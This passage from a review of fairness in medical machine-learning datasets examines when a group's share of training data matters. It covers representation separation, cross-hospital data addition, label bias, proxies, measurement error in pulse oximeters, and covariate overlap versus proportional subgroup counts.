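A last layer in effect draws a boundary through the space of possible representations. Suppose that, for every boundary, the share of sick men on each side differs from the share of sick women by at most ε, and that the same is true of healthy men and women. Then each group's accuracy is within ε of overall accuracy. This holds for both models, which is where the 2 comes from.

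The theorem requires a fixed representation, so it covers fine-tuning the last layer but not the whole network. It guarantees that a group's share matters little when separation is low, but not that it matters a lot when separation is high. The guarantee is also loose. With a distance of 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, it allows a group's accuracy to change by 10 points, whereas the largest effect in the last column of the table is 2 points. The practical value of the hypothesis therefore depends on the experiments.

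### How well separation predicts sensitivity

Shares usually mattered most for the attributes with the most separation. The correlation was statistically significant in all three real datasets when Alloula and colleagues trained only the last layer. When they fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Separation stayed about the same whatever the mix of groups, which may explain why the pattern held outside the theorem's conditions. However, each correlation is based on few attributes. To be significant, a correlation must reach about 0.88 with the five attributes in the skin data and 0.60 with the eleven in the X-ray data.

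To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, they trained an X-ray model with a penalty for representing two groups differently. The measured distance between the groups fell by 13%, and the effect of a group's share of the training data on the model's accuracy for that group fell from 1 percentage point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the model may have become less sensitive to its training data for reasons other than the reduced separation.

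The penalty will probably reduce accuracy somewhat. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removing group information that an ordinary model would use always makes the predictions less informative. The penalty is therefore more useful as an experiment than as a substitute for collecting data.

The most practical test used two large models that other developers had already trained on more than a million radiology images each. Alloula and colleagues first measured separation and used it to predict that balancing the data by imaging procedure or angle of view would help more than balancing by sex or race. Balancing by procedure or view raised average accuracy across groups by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A developer in this position could spend the budget on a better mix of imaging procedures and views.

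### Measuring separation in practice

A developer can repeat the measurement without training any new models:

1. Run labelled records from both groups through the existing model and save the representations, for example 1,024 numbers per X-ray.
2. Separate the records by outcome.
3. For each of the 1,024 numbers, sort both groups' values into 50 bins and calculate the total variation distance.
4. Average the distances over all the numbers and both outcomes.
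5. Do the same for random splits into groups of the same sizes, and compare.

The random splits are needed because small samples inflate the distance. If two groups of 60 people come from the same population, and their values are spread evenly over 50 bins, the expected distance is about 0.5, even though the true distance is 0. With 1,000 people in each group, it is about 0.13. In the skin data, where the smallest group had 60 images, even random splits had distances above 0.25.

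Averaging over single numbers can also hide separation. Two groups can match on each number individually but differ in how the numbers combine, just as a dataset can match a population on sex and on age but contain no older women. The theorem requires the distance between the full distributions, which is never smaller than the average and often larger. A low average is therefore a useful sign, but it doesn't establish the theorem's guarantee.

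Errors in the group labels make groups look more alike than they are. If 10% of the people recorded in each group belong to the other, the measured distance between the groups shrinks by a fifth. Broad categories have a similar effect. Alloula and colleagues warn that a model insensitive to the share of White patients may still be sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group within the "non-White" category. The choice of groups also affects remedies. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues found that correcting for some groupings gave worse results than no correction, and that the best way to help one set of groups was sometimes to correct for a different set.

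Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, try to predict which groups to add and whether adding them matters. They assume that a record's features follow normal distributions. They then use estimates of how easily a model can tell the classes and attributes apart to calculate how accuracy changes with each group's share. In one theoretical case with four groups, equal balance gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes they tried gave at least 91.8%.

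They then tested the method on pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds. Duplicating records until the groups were equal gave the worst-off group an accuracy of 36.6%, compared with 54.1% for the mix they had calculated. This is a favourable case, because they chose starting mixes for which their theory predicted a clear advantage. Their results for discarding records instead contain an error, since the average accuracy across groups (77.7%) is lower than the worst-off group's accuracy (83.7%). Alloula and colleagues advise against exact targets, such as 35% women, because confounding and noise would make them unreliable.

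### Adding records from other hospitals

In the experiments so far, the new records came from the same collection as the old ones, but a hospital that has used all its own records must get more from elsewhere. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this with 12 hospitals from eICU, a US collection of intensive-care records. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its records and then on those plus 1,000 from another hospital. They tested every model on 400 patients from the first hospital.

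Adding the same data often helped one group and harmed another. At one hospital, adding records from any other hospital raised accuracy for Black and White patients but lowered it for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Adding more records from the target hospital usually helped, but it was seldom the best choice.

Adding records from another hospital can harm a group because that hospital's patients and practices may differ. Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 records come from minority patients, 6% of whom die. The hospital adds 1,000 records from a second hospital, 500 of them from minority patients, 12% of whom die. The minority's share of the training data rises from 5% to 27.5%, but the death rate among minority patients in the data rises from 6% to 11.5%. A model trained on the combined data may then overestimate the risk for minority patients at the first hospital.

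The real hospitals differ at least as much. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found that across the same 12 hospitals, the death rate among men ranged from 1.6% to 9.8% and the share of Black patients from 1% to 53%. Hospitals also record different measurements. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that prediction errors can differ between hospitals even among patients for whom the same measurement is available.

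A model can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. If one hospital's X-rays have a distinctive marker and most of its patients are sick, the marker becomes a misleading clue to disease. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding a second hospital's chest X-rays can hurt performance because the model relies on such clues, and that balancing the two hospitals' data sometimes made performance worse.

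Tan and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which hospital's data to add: the hospital with the largest share of the target group, the one with the most records from it, and the one whose patients from that group were most similar to the target hospital's. To measure similarity, they trained a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart, and counted the hospitals as more similar the harder this was. None of the rules reliably predicted which additions would raise accuracy for the group. All three worked for Black patients with one type of neural network, but not for other groups or with the two simpler types of model.

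The similarity rule did somewhat better in the earlier work. Shen and colleagues found that a model trained at one hospital tended to do worse at another the less similar the two hospitals were, with a modest correlation of −0.30. That correlation was for AUC across all patients, and the results for subgroups were erratic.

Small numbers may explain why the rules failed. One of the 12 hospitals had only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven, and one changed prediction would move accuracy for that group by about 14 points. Even a useful rule would be hard to detect with so much noise. A second test, on the MIMIC-IV hospital records, doesn't settle whether the rules work, because its tables appear to pair each group's change in share with another group's change in accuracy.

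### Outcome rates and recalibration

Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was more closely linked to mean discrepancy, their term for the gap between the proportion of a group that the model predicts will die and the proportion that does. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts 4 deaths, the discrepancy is 6 percentage points. At least 6 predictions must be wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 94%. Sources that reduced the discrepancy for a minority group also tended to raise its accuracy.

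Part of this link is arithmetic. As a share of all patients, the discrepancy is the difference between the numbers of missed deaths and false alarms, and the error rate is their sum. If a model raises almost no false alarms, as is common when deaths are rare, the two are nearly equal. The discrepancy is also impractical for choosing a source, because calculating it requires a model trained on each candidate's data and the actual outcomes at the target hospital, which are enough to calculate the accuracy directly.

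Recalibration addresses the outcome rate more directly. It adjusts a model's predicted probabilities so that, for example, about 20% of patients with a 20% predicted risk of death die. Tan and colleagues recalibrated their models with 200 further records and concluded that recalibration with well-chosen data generally worked best. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital.

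| Group | Added hospital | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Best | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Black | Median | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Black | Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | Best | +6.1 | +8.7 |
| Other | Median | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | Best | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| White | Median | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| White | Worst | −3.4 | +1.2 |

The conclusion holds in every case only for White patients. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst choice of hospital worse. One likely reason is that the 200 records had the same mix of hospitals and groups as the training data, so recalibrating on them adjusted the model to the average patient in that mix.

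*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a system that predicts whether an infection will resist antibiotics, can adjust its predictions to a hospital's own rate of resistance. The hospital enters its rate, and the program multiplies the predicted odds of resistance by the ratio of the local odds to the odds in the training data. If 10% of infections in the training data were resistant and the local rate is 5%, a prediction of 20% becomes about 11%. The method needs no retraining, but it assumes that resistant infections have the same characteristics at every hospital, and that treatable infections do too.

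### How far the two studies agree

Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the data is a poor guide to whether adding more of its records will help, as did Tan and colleagues. Both teams also found that the source of the data can matter more than demographic attributes. In the skin images, the share from each source had more than twice the effect of the share of each sex.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a measure of distance can predict the benefit of rebalancing. Alloula and colleagues compared two groups within a trained model's representation, to find out whether one group's records can substitute for another's. Tan and colleagues compared patients of the same group at two hospitals, using the recorded data rather than a learned representation. One could combine the approaches by running both hospitals'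 patients through one trained model and measuring the separation between hospitals within each group, but the samples for the smallest groups in eICU would be too small for a reliable estimate.

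## How can a model be unfair when every group is proportionally represented?

A dataset can contain every group in its true proportion, with a PPR of 1 for each, and still hold misleading information about one of them. Doctors may have missed the disease more often in that group, measured its members less accurately, or seen only its sickest members.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, define dataset bias by what a perfect model would learn. In an unbiased dataset, a model that already has the visible signs of disease gains nothing from knowing the patient's group. They describe three ways in which this condition fails:

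- In an annotation disparity, people or programs label groups by different criteria.
- In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups.
- In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group's records than in another's.

### Biased labels

Models learn from recorded labels, which may be wrong more often for one group than for others. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare need. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* reports that the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. Costs understate a group's need if the health system spends less on that group at the same level of illness.

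Label bias, the systematic mislabelling of one group, can also go undetected in testing. Suppose 100 women have a disease and doctors diagnose only 70 of them. A model that exactly reproduces the diagnoses misses 30% of the sick women, yet it gets a perfect score on a benchmark labelled by the same doctors. A model that finds all 100 appears to raise 30 false alarms.

The harm from mislabelling one group's data depends on whether the model can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, then tested the models on correct labels. They found no significant harm where a second model identified the group with an AUC below 0.9. In those cases the model applies the same rule to both groups, so the other group's correct labels outweigh the errors. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, as in chest X-rays, the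 mislabelled group lost more accuracy.

Even the largest group can suffer. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. Hologic scanners produced 89% of the images, GE scanners 8.3% and Fujifilm scanners 2.7%. For one scanner make at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" on the images of 30% of patients in the milder of two dense categories.

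When the errors affected only Fujifilm images, the true positive rate for Fujifilm fell from 92% to 75%, and the rates for the other makes hardly changed. When the errors affected Hologic images, the result depended on the validation set, the records that developers hold back to choose settings such as the decision threshold. The rate for Hologic was 90% with correct validation labels, but 52% when those labels contained the same errors. The threshold became too strict because Stanley and colleagues set it to give a false positive rate of 10%, and the wrong labels made some correct detections count as false positives. Correct validation labels prevented most of the harm to Hologic, the majority make, but did little for Fujifilm or GE when the errors were in their images.

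Not every gap comes from labels. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists were not disproportionately uncertain about any subgroup's CheXpert X-rays, which suggests that label noise was not a major cause of bias there. However, this finding can't rule out errors that radiologists share. If they all overlook the same signs in women, they will agree on the wrong label.

### Removing a group or mislabelling it

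*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of missing records and wrong labels in eight combinations of dataset and attribute. The tasks were to predict income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS), a community's rate of violent crime (Crime), employment (Folktables, from US census surveys), credit risk (German), chest diseases (the NIH X-rays) and skin tumours (Fitzpatrick17k, a set of clinical photographs).

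In one arm of the experiment, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training records. In the other, they kept the records but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test sets unaltered and repeated each run ten times. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points, for neural networks on the image data and logistic regression on all other data. The last column shows how well a separate model could identify the group from the other features.

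| Dataset and attribute | No change | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | AUC for identifying the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
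| German, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

In the NIH X-ray data, removing every woman from the training set raised the gap between men and women from 0.01 to 0.06. Changing 20% of women's positive labels to negative raised it to 0.09. Changing all of them raised it to 0.48, because the model then detected only 3% of women's positive cases instead of 44%.

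Removing 80% of a group changed the gap by no more than 0.03 in any setting. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two settings, the NIH X-rays and the Adult dataset grouped by gender. The Adult result is the clear exception to the general result, since removing all women had the same effect as flipping 20% of their positive labels. With random forests, which average many decision trees, removing them raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.30. These results fit the experiments that vary only a group's share, in which the largest losses occur when that share is close to zero.

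Ceccon and colleagues then combined the two problems. With 20% of the positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller in six of the eight settings when the group was left out than when it was included. They conclude that omission may be preferable when labels are biased, but the evidence better supports the weaker claim that omission can be no worse. Only one of the six reductions, for marital status in the Adult dataset, was more than twice its standard deviation, and omission narrowed that gap even with the original labels.

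A stable gap can also hide serious harm. In COMPAS, where a positive label means that a person did not reoffend, flipping all the positive labels left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.15 instead of 0.17. But the share of non-reoffenders whom the model identified fell from 85% to 22% among white defendants and from 68% to 7% among Black defendants.

The comparison between the two arms is somewhat uneven. Removing records withholds information, while flipping labels adds false information, so the extreme version of flipping is almost certain to do more damage. The 20% arm is more realistic, since no hospital records every sick woman as healthy, and it significantly widened the gap in four of the eight settings. But Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels at random, whereas doctors are more likely to miss mild or ambiguous cases.

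The choice of datasets also matters, because in several of them the same prediction rule may work for both groups. In Folktables, the model found 79% of the employed people in the smaller racial groups when the training data included those groups, and 78% when it included only white people. Leaving a group out would probably do more harm in diagnosis, if the disease looked different in that group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that representation is generally unimportant, and Ceccon and colleagues warn against using it to justify neglecting inclusion.

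Finally, even an unaltered test set can have incorrect labels. For example, a program extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, and any errors it made more often for one sex remain in the test data.

### Proxies for group membership

A proxy is a feature that reveals a person's group without recording it, such as a first name on a job application. In the four settings in the table where a model could identify the group with an AUC above 0.9, flipping all the positive labels produced gaps of 0.48 to 0.67. In the two settings where the AUC was below 0.7, COMPAS and Folktables, the gap didn't change significantly. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from Adult one at a time, flipping labels widened the gap less.

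Proxies therefore let a model apply a label error to one group. Removing the proxies doesn't correct the error and may spread it to everyone, as seems to have happened in COMPAS.

Balancing the groups doesn't remove proxies either. In an early demonstration, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues used photographs with labelled objects from COCO and photographs with labelled actions from imSitu. They discarded images until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women, a stricter condition than equal numbers of men and women overall.

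They then trained one program to guess a person's gender from the model's outputs, and another to guess it from the true labels, with enough random errors added to match the model's accuracy. The difference between the two programs' success rates measures how much the model amplifies the link between the labels and gender. Balancing the data barely changed this difference, which went from 9.9 to 10.4 percentage points in COCO and from 20.5 to 21.6 in imSitu.

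Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. Suppose children often appear in cooking scenes and, across all the photographs, appear more often with women than with men. A model that treats children as a sign of cooking will predict cooking too often for women, even if the cooking scenes contain equal numbers of men and women.

The result is weaker evidence of unfairness than it may seem. Balancing COCO reduced the success rate for guessing gender from the model's outputs, from 70% to 63%, but the rate for guessing it from yes-or-no labels fell by about as much. The comparison was also uneven, because those labels contain less information than the model's detailed scores. A model's scores can also reveal gender even if the model makes no more mistakes for women than for men.

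### Features that measure one group less well

Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen from the light that a fingertip absorbs, and skin pigmentation affects the reading. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* examined five oximeter models that England's National Health Service supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the same true oxygen level, all five gave higher readings for people with darker skin. They therefore missed dangerously low oxygen more often in these patients, but also gave fewer false alarms.

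The oximeters' overall accuracy hardly reflected the problem, because the shift was small compared with the ordinary variation in readings. But a small shift matters a great deal near a treatment cut-off. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study in which oximeters read 92% to 96% while the true oxygen level was below 88%. This happened in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

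*From Algorithm to Bedside* points out that the error matters for every AI model that takes oxygen saturation as an input. If 10% of patients have darker skin and supply 10% of the records, the model mostly learns what a reading means for everyone else. More records from darker-skinned patients would help only if the data also include their true oxygen levels or later outcomes, and if the model can identify whose readings are too high.

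A model may be able to infer patients' ethnicity indirectly. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that a model could predict ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings with an AUC of 0.72. The AUC was 0.60 when oxygen measurements from an arterial line replaced the oximeter readings. The oximeter's measurement error thus acts as a proxy for ethnicity, even in a dataset that doesn't record ethnicity.

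### Harder predictions and shared thresholds

Some diseases are harder to detect in one group than in another, no matter how many of that group's records are in the data. Jones and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which presents differently in men and women because of natural differences in breast density. They conclude that a disease that presents differently across groups is not guaranteed to be equally predictable in all of them. In such cases, a performance gap between groups is weak evidence that the model is faulty.

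But a group with more errors isn't always harder to predict. Suppose a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well in two groups, so the AUC is the same for both, but its scores are generally higher in one. If both groups have the same decision threshold, the model will find more of the sick patients in the higher-scoring group and also raise more false alarms there.

This pattern appears to be common in chest X-ray models. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 of them at each of two hospitals. None had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital, but false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease.

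The pattern persisted when Lotfinia and colleagues used a race-balanced set of X-rays to pretrain the part of the model that converts images into features. They recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining. But how well a threshold works depends on the labels used to set it, and a difference may exist even if it isn't statistically significant.

Such gaps can arise without any error in the data when an outcome is more common in one group than in another. In the Adult dataset, about 45% of married people earn more than $50,000, compared with 7% of unmarried people. Ceccon and colleagues' model, trained on the unaltered data, found 65% of the married high earners but 29% of the unmarried ones. When an outcome is rare in a group, the model estimates a probability above 50% for few members of that group, so it misses most of those who have the outcome.

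### An unusual mix of people within a group

Selection within groups distorts what a model learns, just as it distorts survey estimates. Jones and colleagues describe a dataset of skin lesions that includes only people who can reach a dermatology clinic. Suppose 10% of lesions are malignant in each of two groups, but members of one group see a dermatologist only when a lesion looks alarming, so 30% of their recorded lesions are malignant. A model trained on these records will tend to overestimate that group's risk in a screening programme open to everyone.

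The mix can also affect how the disease appears in the data. In another of their examples, doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere. A model trained on these scans learns the signs of advanced disease for that region and may miss earlier cases there.

Differences in age or disease rates can also explain part of an apparent gap between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who resampled test sets to adjust for such differences between racial groups and found that some of the gaps in error rates shrank.

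The people most affected by a model's unfairness may not belong to any group an auditor would think to count. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an automated search for subgroups in chest X-ray data, where a model's task was to detect an enlarged heart. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the subgroups the search found, a wider range than across the recorded groups. In one subgroup, the model diagnosed the condition far too often, and its accuracy was 26 percentage points lower than for everyone else.

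Some of that range reflects the condition's prevalence, which varied from 8% to 61%. Searching through many subgroups also tends to find larger gaps than comparing men and women. Even so, accuracy in 8 of 17 subgroups differed significantly from accuracy for everyone else, and matching the population on sex, age and race would not necessarily correct these differences.

### A case from skin cancer

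Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, present HAM10000 as a real case where proportional shares were not enough. This widely used dataset contains 10,015 images of skin lesions from Australia and Austria. About 5% of the images show dark skin, which the researchers consider close to the share in the source population. They trained five neural networks on the dataset to recognise malignant lesions, then tested the networks on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia. The table shows the results for ResNet50, the most accurate of the five on the Colombian images. The numbers of malignant lesions are calculated from the reported rates.

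| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions in the test set | 79 of 107 | 19 of 58 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 65.5% |
| Malignant lesions that the model flagged | 88.6% | 78.9% |
| Benign lesions that the model cleared | 71.4% | 59.0% |
| Flagged lesions that were malignant (precision) | 89.7% | 48.4% |

The large gap in precision appeared in all five networks. Morales-Forero and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the models miss cancers in people with darker skin, but low precision means that many of the lesions flagged as cancer are false alarms. Precision also depends on how common cancer is in the test set. If 74% of the darker-skin lesions had been malignant, as among the lighter-skin ones, ResNet50's precision for darker skin would have been about 84% with the same error rates.

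The other gaps are less certain. ResNet50 showed no statistically significant difference in malignant lesions found or benign lesions cleared. The paper reports significant differences in benign lesions cleared for two other networks, but its tests appear to use all the images in each group instead of only the benign ones. When only the benign images are counted, neither difference is significant in an exact test.

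It is also unclear whether HAM10000 is proportional. The dataset doesn't record skin tone, so the 5% is an estimate. The population ratio of 22 to 1 appears to come from melanoma rates, which are 22 and 0.9 per 100,000 in lighter- and darker-skinned people. Those rates give the ratio of patients only if the two groups are the same size. The move to a new clinic also affected everyone. One network cleared 56% of benign lesions in HAM10000 but fewer than 5% in the Colombian images.

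The case is therefore suggestive at best, but the proposal that Morales-Forero and colleagues draw from it doesn't depend on these results. They argue that representativeness should be judged by a model's results instead of the make-up of its data. For each measure that experts consider important, an auditor subtracts the model's overall result from its result for the subgroup:

difference = result for the subgroup − result for the whole population

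The model passes if every difference is within a tolerance that the experts set in advance, and it has to pass again in each new population. ResNet50 detected 78.9% of malignant lesions on darker skin, 7.8 percentage points below its overall rate of 86.7%. It would fail with a tolerance of 5 points and pass with a tolerance of 10.

This test can detect problems that a PPR cannot, but it requires a finished model and enough correctly labelled records from each group. With only 19 malignant lesions on darker skin, the 78.9% has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 94%. The choice of measure also matters, because a model can fail a tolerance on precision simply because a disease is rarer in one group.

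### Which causes new data can repair

More records help if they supply something the dataset lacks. Jones and colleagues recommend collecting more data or rebalancing it when unequal access to care has distorted how common a disease appears. If a disease looks different because of when or how patients were scanned, they know of no general remedy except better data. If the labels are biased, they suggest relabelling the records by one consistent policy, because correcting the errors mathematically requires strong assumptions about how they arose. The table applies this reasoning to each cause.

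| Cause | Effect of more records collected in the same way | More useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | They repeat the error | Relabel all groups by the same criteria |
| A feature that measures one group less well | They help only if the model can recognise the affected people and learn from correct outcomes | Use a better instrument |
| Proxies | They leave the link with the group intact | Correct the error that the proxies transmit |
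| A harder prediction task | They reduce chance error but not the remaining uncertainty | Add more informative measurements |
| An unusual mix of people | They repeat the same selection | Recruit the kinds of people who are missing |

Some differences between groups don't need to be corrected. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and a model that ignored age would make worse predictions. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether a difference would remain in an unbiased setting, as the link between age and Alzheimer's disease would. A difference that exists only because some people can't reach a clinic would disappear.

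If records show less disease among women, women may have less of it, or doctors may diagnose it less often in women who have it. The labels need changing only in the second case, and the dataset alone can't show which explanation is right.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure of label bias that compares how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group. In most of their datasets, the measure rose as they flipped more labels, though it barely rose in COMPAS. It would also rise if a disease were harder to detect in one group, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as a more reliable test on a random sample of patients from each group.

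## Does covariate overlap matter more than subgroup counts?

Even with accurate labels and measurements, a developer must decide whose records to collect, and counting subgroups may be the wrong way to decide. Reweighting a skewed dataset can show how well a model performs in the target population if the dataset contains every relevant combination of characteristics and people with the same characteristics have the same average outcomes in the dataset and the population. If a combination is missing from the dataset, reweighting cannot make up for it.

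This critique of subgroup counts is mathematically correct. Its practical value depends on how often its conditions hold and whether anyone can check them.

### The weighted-average identity

A covariate is a measured characteristic that may affect the outcome or the model's error. Let x stand for one combination of covariates, such as "female, aged 65 or over". T(x) is the combination's share of the target population, D(x) is its share of the dataset, and e(x) is the model's average error for people who have it. The model's error in the target population is:

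Σ T(x) × e(x)

The plain average over the dataset uses D(x) instead of T(x), so it is usually wrong if the shares differ. An importance weight of T(x)/D(x) for each record corrects it:

Σ D(x) × [T(x)/D(x)] × e(x) = Σ T(x) × e(x)

D(x) cancels, so the weighted average is right however skewed the dataset is. The calculation relies on two assumptions. Stability means that e(x) is the same in the dataset as in the target population. Covariate overlap, also called positivity, means that D(x) is above zero wherever T(x) is, so the dataset's support (the set of combinations that can occur in it) includes the target population's. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, set out the same two assumptions for studies of treatments.

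Where overlap fails, the weight would require division by zero. If a share m of the target population has combinations that are absent from the data, the best weights can do is to reproduce the average for everyone else. The remaining error is:

m × (average for the people covered − average for the people missing)

Huang (2024) derives this result for treatment effects in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*. Adding more records of the same kinds of people, or measuring more characteristics of the people already in the data, would change neither term.

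Overlap depends on which combinations of covariates can appear in a sample, even if a particular sample lacks some of them. A random sample may miss a rare combination by chance, but a larger sample would eventually include it. If a study excludes everyone under 18, however, enlarging it will not add any children.

### A balanced dataset that fails and a skewed one that works

In this invented example, each combination of sex and age makes up a quarter of the target population. The last column gives a model's true accuracy for each combination, and the average across combinations is 85%.

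| | Target population | Dataset A | Dataset B | Weight in B | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 25% | 50% | 15% | 1.67 | 95% |
| Older women | 25% | 0% | 5% | 5 | 70% |
| Younger men | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 90% |
| Older men | 25% | 50% | 30% | 0.83 | 85% |

Dataset A has a PPR of 1 for women, men, younger people and older people. As a benchmark, it gives an accuracy of 90%, which is 5 points too high. It has no data on half of the population, so from this dataset alone, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

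Dataset B would fail an audit of subgroup counts because its PPR is outside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2 for every group: 0.4 for women, 1.6 for men, 0.7 for older people and 1.3 for younger people. It gives an accuracy of 88.25% without weights and the correct 85% with them. The weights also halve the effective sample size, which makes the estimate less precise.

A PPR of 1 for each attribute is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct result. Matching the joint shares would be sufficient, given stability, because every combination would then be present with a weight of 1. Overlap is a weaker requirement than matching the joint shares, and a different one from matching the marginal shares.

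### The debate over representative samples

In a related debate in epidemiology, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argued in *Why representativeness should be avoided* that scientific studies do not need representative samples, though opinion polls and public-health work may. They pointed out that immunologists deliberately experiment on hamsters that are very unlike the average hamster. In their view, representative samples lead to statements about particular populations, while general knowledge comes from studies that separate the effect of one cause from the effects of others.

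In *On representativeness*, Elwood (2013) supported Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch. He noted that doctors use trial results from other countries and earlier years without assuming that the participants resembled their own patients. He also considers comparisons within UK Biobank, a large British health study, valid even though it enrolled only about 5.5% of the people it approached. However, he called representativeness critical for studies that measure how common something is. In their rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) wrote that all three invited commentaries agreed with them.

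Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) replied to Stang and Jöckel in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*, rejecting the idea that representative samples help to show how an effect varies between groups. The arithmetic supports their view for small groups, since a proportional sample includes too few members to measure any but the largest differences.

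Sikorski and colleagues think that Rothman and colleagues conflated two purposes, estimating an effect in one population and understanding how that effect varies with other factors. If researchers know how common each factor is in the target population, Sikorski and colleagues always prefer a sample spread more evenly over the factors than the population is. Such a sample can still be used to estimate the population effect, because the known shares supply the weights in the weighted-average identity.

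Messinger, Brearley and colleagues (2025) treat representation as a test of scientific rigour in *Representation and generalizability in clinical research*. They cite a review of vaccine trials from 2011 to 2020 in which nearly half of the trials had no American Indian or Alaska Native participants, so nobody could analyse whether the vaccines worked differently for them. But they consider representation adequate when every group is present in sufficient numbers. This is closer to requiring a minimum count for every group than to requiring a participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR) of 1, which guarantees no minimum.

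Another of their examples is the Women's Health Initiative, which tested hormone therapy on women aged 50 to 79 and found that it increased the risk of heart disease and stroke. Gynaecologists who treat women under 60 still dispute that the result applies to their patients, because women usually start the therapy when they are younger and healthier than most of the participants were. The dispute is about age, health and time since menopause, which a count of the women in the trial would not show.

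The weakest part of the case against representative samples is the assumption that comparisons among volunteers are valid. Among All of Us volunteers, past cancer was far more strongly linked to death than in a random sample of the population, even after demographic adjustment. One likely reason is how people came to join. A volunteer sample can therefore include every demographic combination and still fail the stability condition.

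### Treatment effects and predictions

Conclusions about treatment effects don't carry over directly to models that predict outcomes. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a disease by 5 percentage points at every age, and the risk without it is 10% for younger people and 30% for older people. A trial that excludes older people would still give the right effect for them. But a risk model trained on the same participants would have no basis for predicting more than 10% for an untreated older person, which is 20 points below the actual risk.

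A study of a treatment needs overlap only on characteristics that change the effect, while a prediction model needs it on characteristics that change the outcome, which is usually a longer list. The treatment study also needs both treated and untreated people of each relevant kind. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) call this requirement "positivity" in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, so the word can refer to who receives a treatment as well as to who is in the data.

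Predictions can also rely on characteristics that don't cause the outcome. Bashir and colleagues give the example of yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease because smoking causes both. A model that uses fingertip color could succeed in one town and fail in another where many people have stained fingers from working with dyes. Both towns would contain people with yellow and ordinary fingertips, so overlap would hold on that characteristic, but stability would fail unless the data also recorded smoking.

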